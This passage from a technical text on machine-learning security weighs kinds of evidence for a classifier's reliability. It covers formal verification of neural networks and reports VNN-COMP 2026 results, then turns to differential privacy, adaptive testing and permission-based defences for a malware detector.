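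The certificate also covers only small additive changes to the input. A malware author who rewrites a program may change hundreds of the classifier's input values by large amounts without changing what the program does. The full title of *Position* includes the warning "Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security".

### Proving a property of the network itself

Formal verification checks the network by calculation instead of sampling. The engineer gives the network, a set of permitted inputs and the required property to a program called a verifier. The verifier tries either to prove that the property holds for every permitted input or to find a counterexample, but it may run out of time before doing either.

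Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and its score is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The verifier must prove that the score never exceeds 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding their limits shows only that the score is at most 2. The verifier can then split the problem into the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. In each case, one term is 0 and the other is at most 1, so the score is at most 1. Fifty such units could require 2^50 cases, or about 10^15, so practical verifiers calculate tighter limits to avoid most of the splits.

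In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how far the method now extends. The table shows some results for the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
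| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000–1.5 million | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Difficulty depends on the allowed changes to the image and the network's operations, as well as the network's size. The VGGNet16 problems range from changing one pixel to changing all of them, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The organisers of the transformer and CIFAR-100 problems also removed cases that a simple method could prove, so the table understates the success rate on ordinary images.

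A proof about a region of a classifier's input space may not cover the attack the engineer is concerned about. The sentence filters, for example, take as input 30 numbers computed from each sentence. The verifier checks a box around the numbers for several rewordings of one sentence, but the numbers for another rewording may fall outside that box.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The tool in fourth place gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers, and the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no competitor proved more than 123. The organisers had removed the cases with known counterexamples, so false proofs could have gone unnoticed. Verifiers' proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, which can change its answer for inputs very close to the decision boundary. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and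 colleagues, is for verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check.

Verification can be combined with a test set to bound adversarial risk. One CIFAR-10 network in the report correctly classifies 83.5% of 10,000 test images, and the verifier proved that 66.0% of all the images keep their correct label under every change of up to 2/255 per colour value. If nobody had used those images to choose the network, Hoeffding's inequality would bound its adversarial risk at about 35% with 95% confidence. That bound is high but informative, unlike the covering bounds for deep networks under attack. For a network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the proportion of images proved at that limit falls to 35.5%.

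### Differential privacy for training data

Robustness and average error do not measure how much a model reveals about its training data. To support a claim about that, the engineer needs differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model. Privacy audits test this limit. The usual training method limits how far each example can move the weights in one step, then adds enough random noise to hide a movement of that size.

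Under differential privacy with ε = 1, an attacker who starts with even odds on whether a record was in the training data can become at most 73% sure. With ε = 8, the limit is 99.97%, which gives almost no protection. Most practical versions also allow a small probability that the limit fails. If ε = 1 applies to each record, a person who contributed ten records is protected only at ε = 10.

Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model, with differential privacy from the start. Its developers call it the largest openly released model trained this way, and their tests detected no memorised training text. They acknowledge that it is still less useful than models trained without differential privacy.

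The proof concerns the training procedure, so nobody can tell from the finished weights alone whether it applies. If a bug leaves out the noise, the proof doesn't apply, even though the model may look the same. A privacy audit might expose such a bug but cannot rule one out, so the engineer has to keep evidence of how training ran.

### Attackers outside any stated set

No theorem about the classifier covers an unrestricted attacker, so adaptive testing is the best available check. The testers know how the defence works, see the classifier's outputs and change their attack after each failure. If they find a way through, the claim that the defence is secure is false. If 100 independent teams all fail, an exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of about 3% on the success rate of similar teams, at 95% confidence. This bound does not apply to a better-funded team or one with a new technique.

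The rest of the protection must come from the system around the detector. The engineer assumes a malicious program gets through and asks what it can reach. If new programs cannot write to the backups, one that the detector misses cannot encrypt them unless it also defeats the permission system. This argument does not depend on the detector's error rate.

A second detector gives weaker protection than its own error rate suggests, because an attacker will look for files that both detectors miss. If one detector misses 1% of malicious files and another misses 5%, 0.05% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 1% get past both when the second also misses every file the first misses.

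### Matching the claim to the evidence

| Claim | Suitable evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average error is low on the usual source | A fresh test set | Repeated use, a changed source, rare kinds of file |
| Average error is low, with no data to set aside | A PAC-Bayes or compression bound | Often loose; needs the same source and a prior fixed in advance |
| One input keeps its label under stated changes | Randomised smoothing or formal verification | Larger or different changes; sampling or software errors |
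| Few inputs from the source have a harmful change | Verification of every input in a fresh test set | The same limits on changes and source |
| The model reveals little about any one training record | Differentially private training | Mistakes in the code, a large ε, several records from one person |
| Damage stays limited under unforeseen attacks | Adaptive testing and restricted permissions | Attacks nobody tried; failures in the other controls |

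Covering-number bounds remain useful for questions that arise before there is a detector to test, such as how many files to collect. For the ten-weight classifier at ε = 0.01, about 40,000 training files reduce the last term of the simple bound to 0.03, whatever function training returns. For a deep network, the same calculation usually greatly overestimates the data needed, so a small pilot study is a better guide.

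Covering numbers also help to compare network designs. Doubling the depth of a fully connected network roughly quadruples its metric entropy, while restricting the weights can remove most of that growth. This comparison is between the sets of functions the designs can represent, so choosing between two trained networks still requires a test set.

Testing cannot prove that learning is possible for every source of data, because it covers only one detector on one source. If a class has a finite cover at every scale in the domain infinity norm, the simple derivation shows that, for every source, the generalisation gap for a bounded loss that changes gradually shrinks to zero as the sample grows. An engineer can use the same cover to prove this for adversarial risk, before training a detector or seeing an attack.
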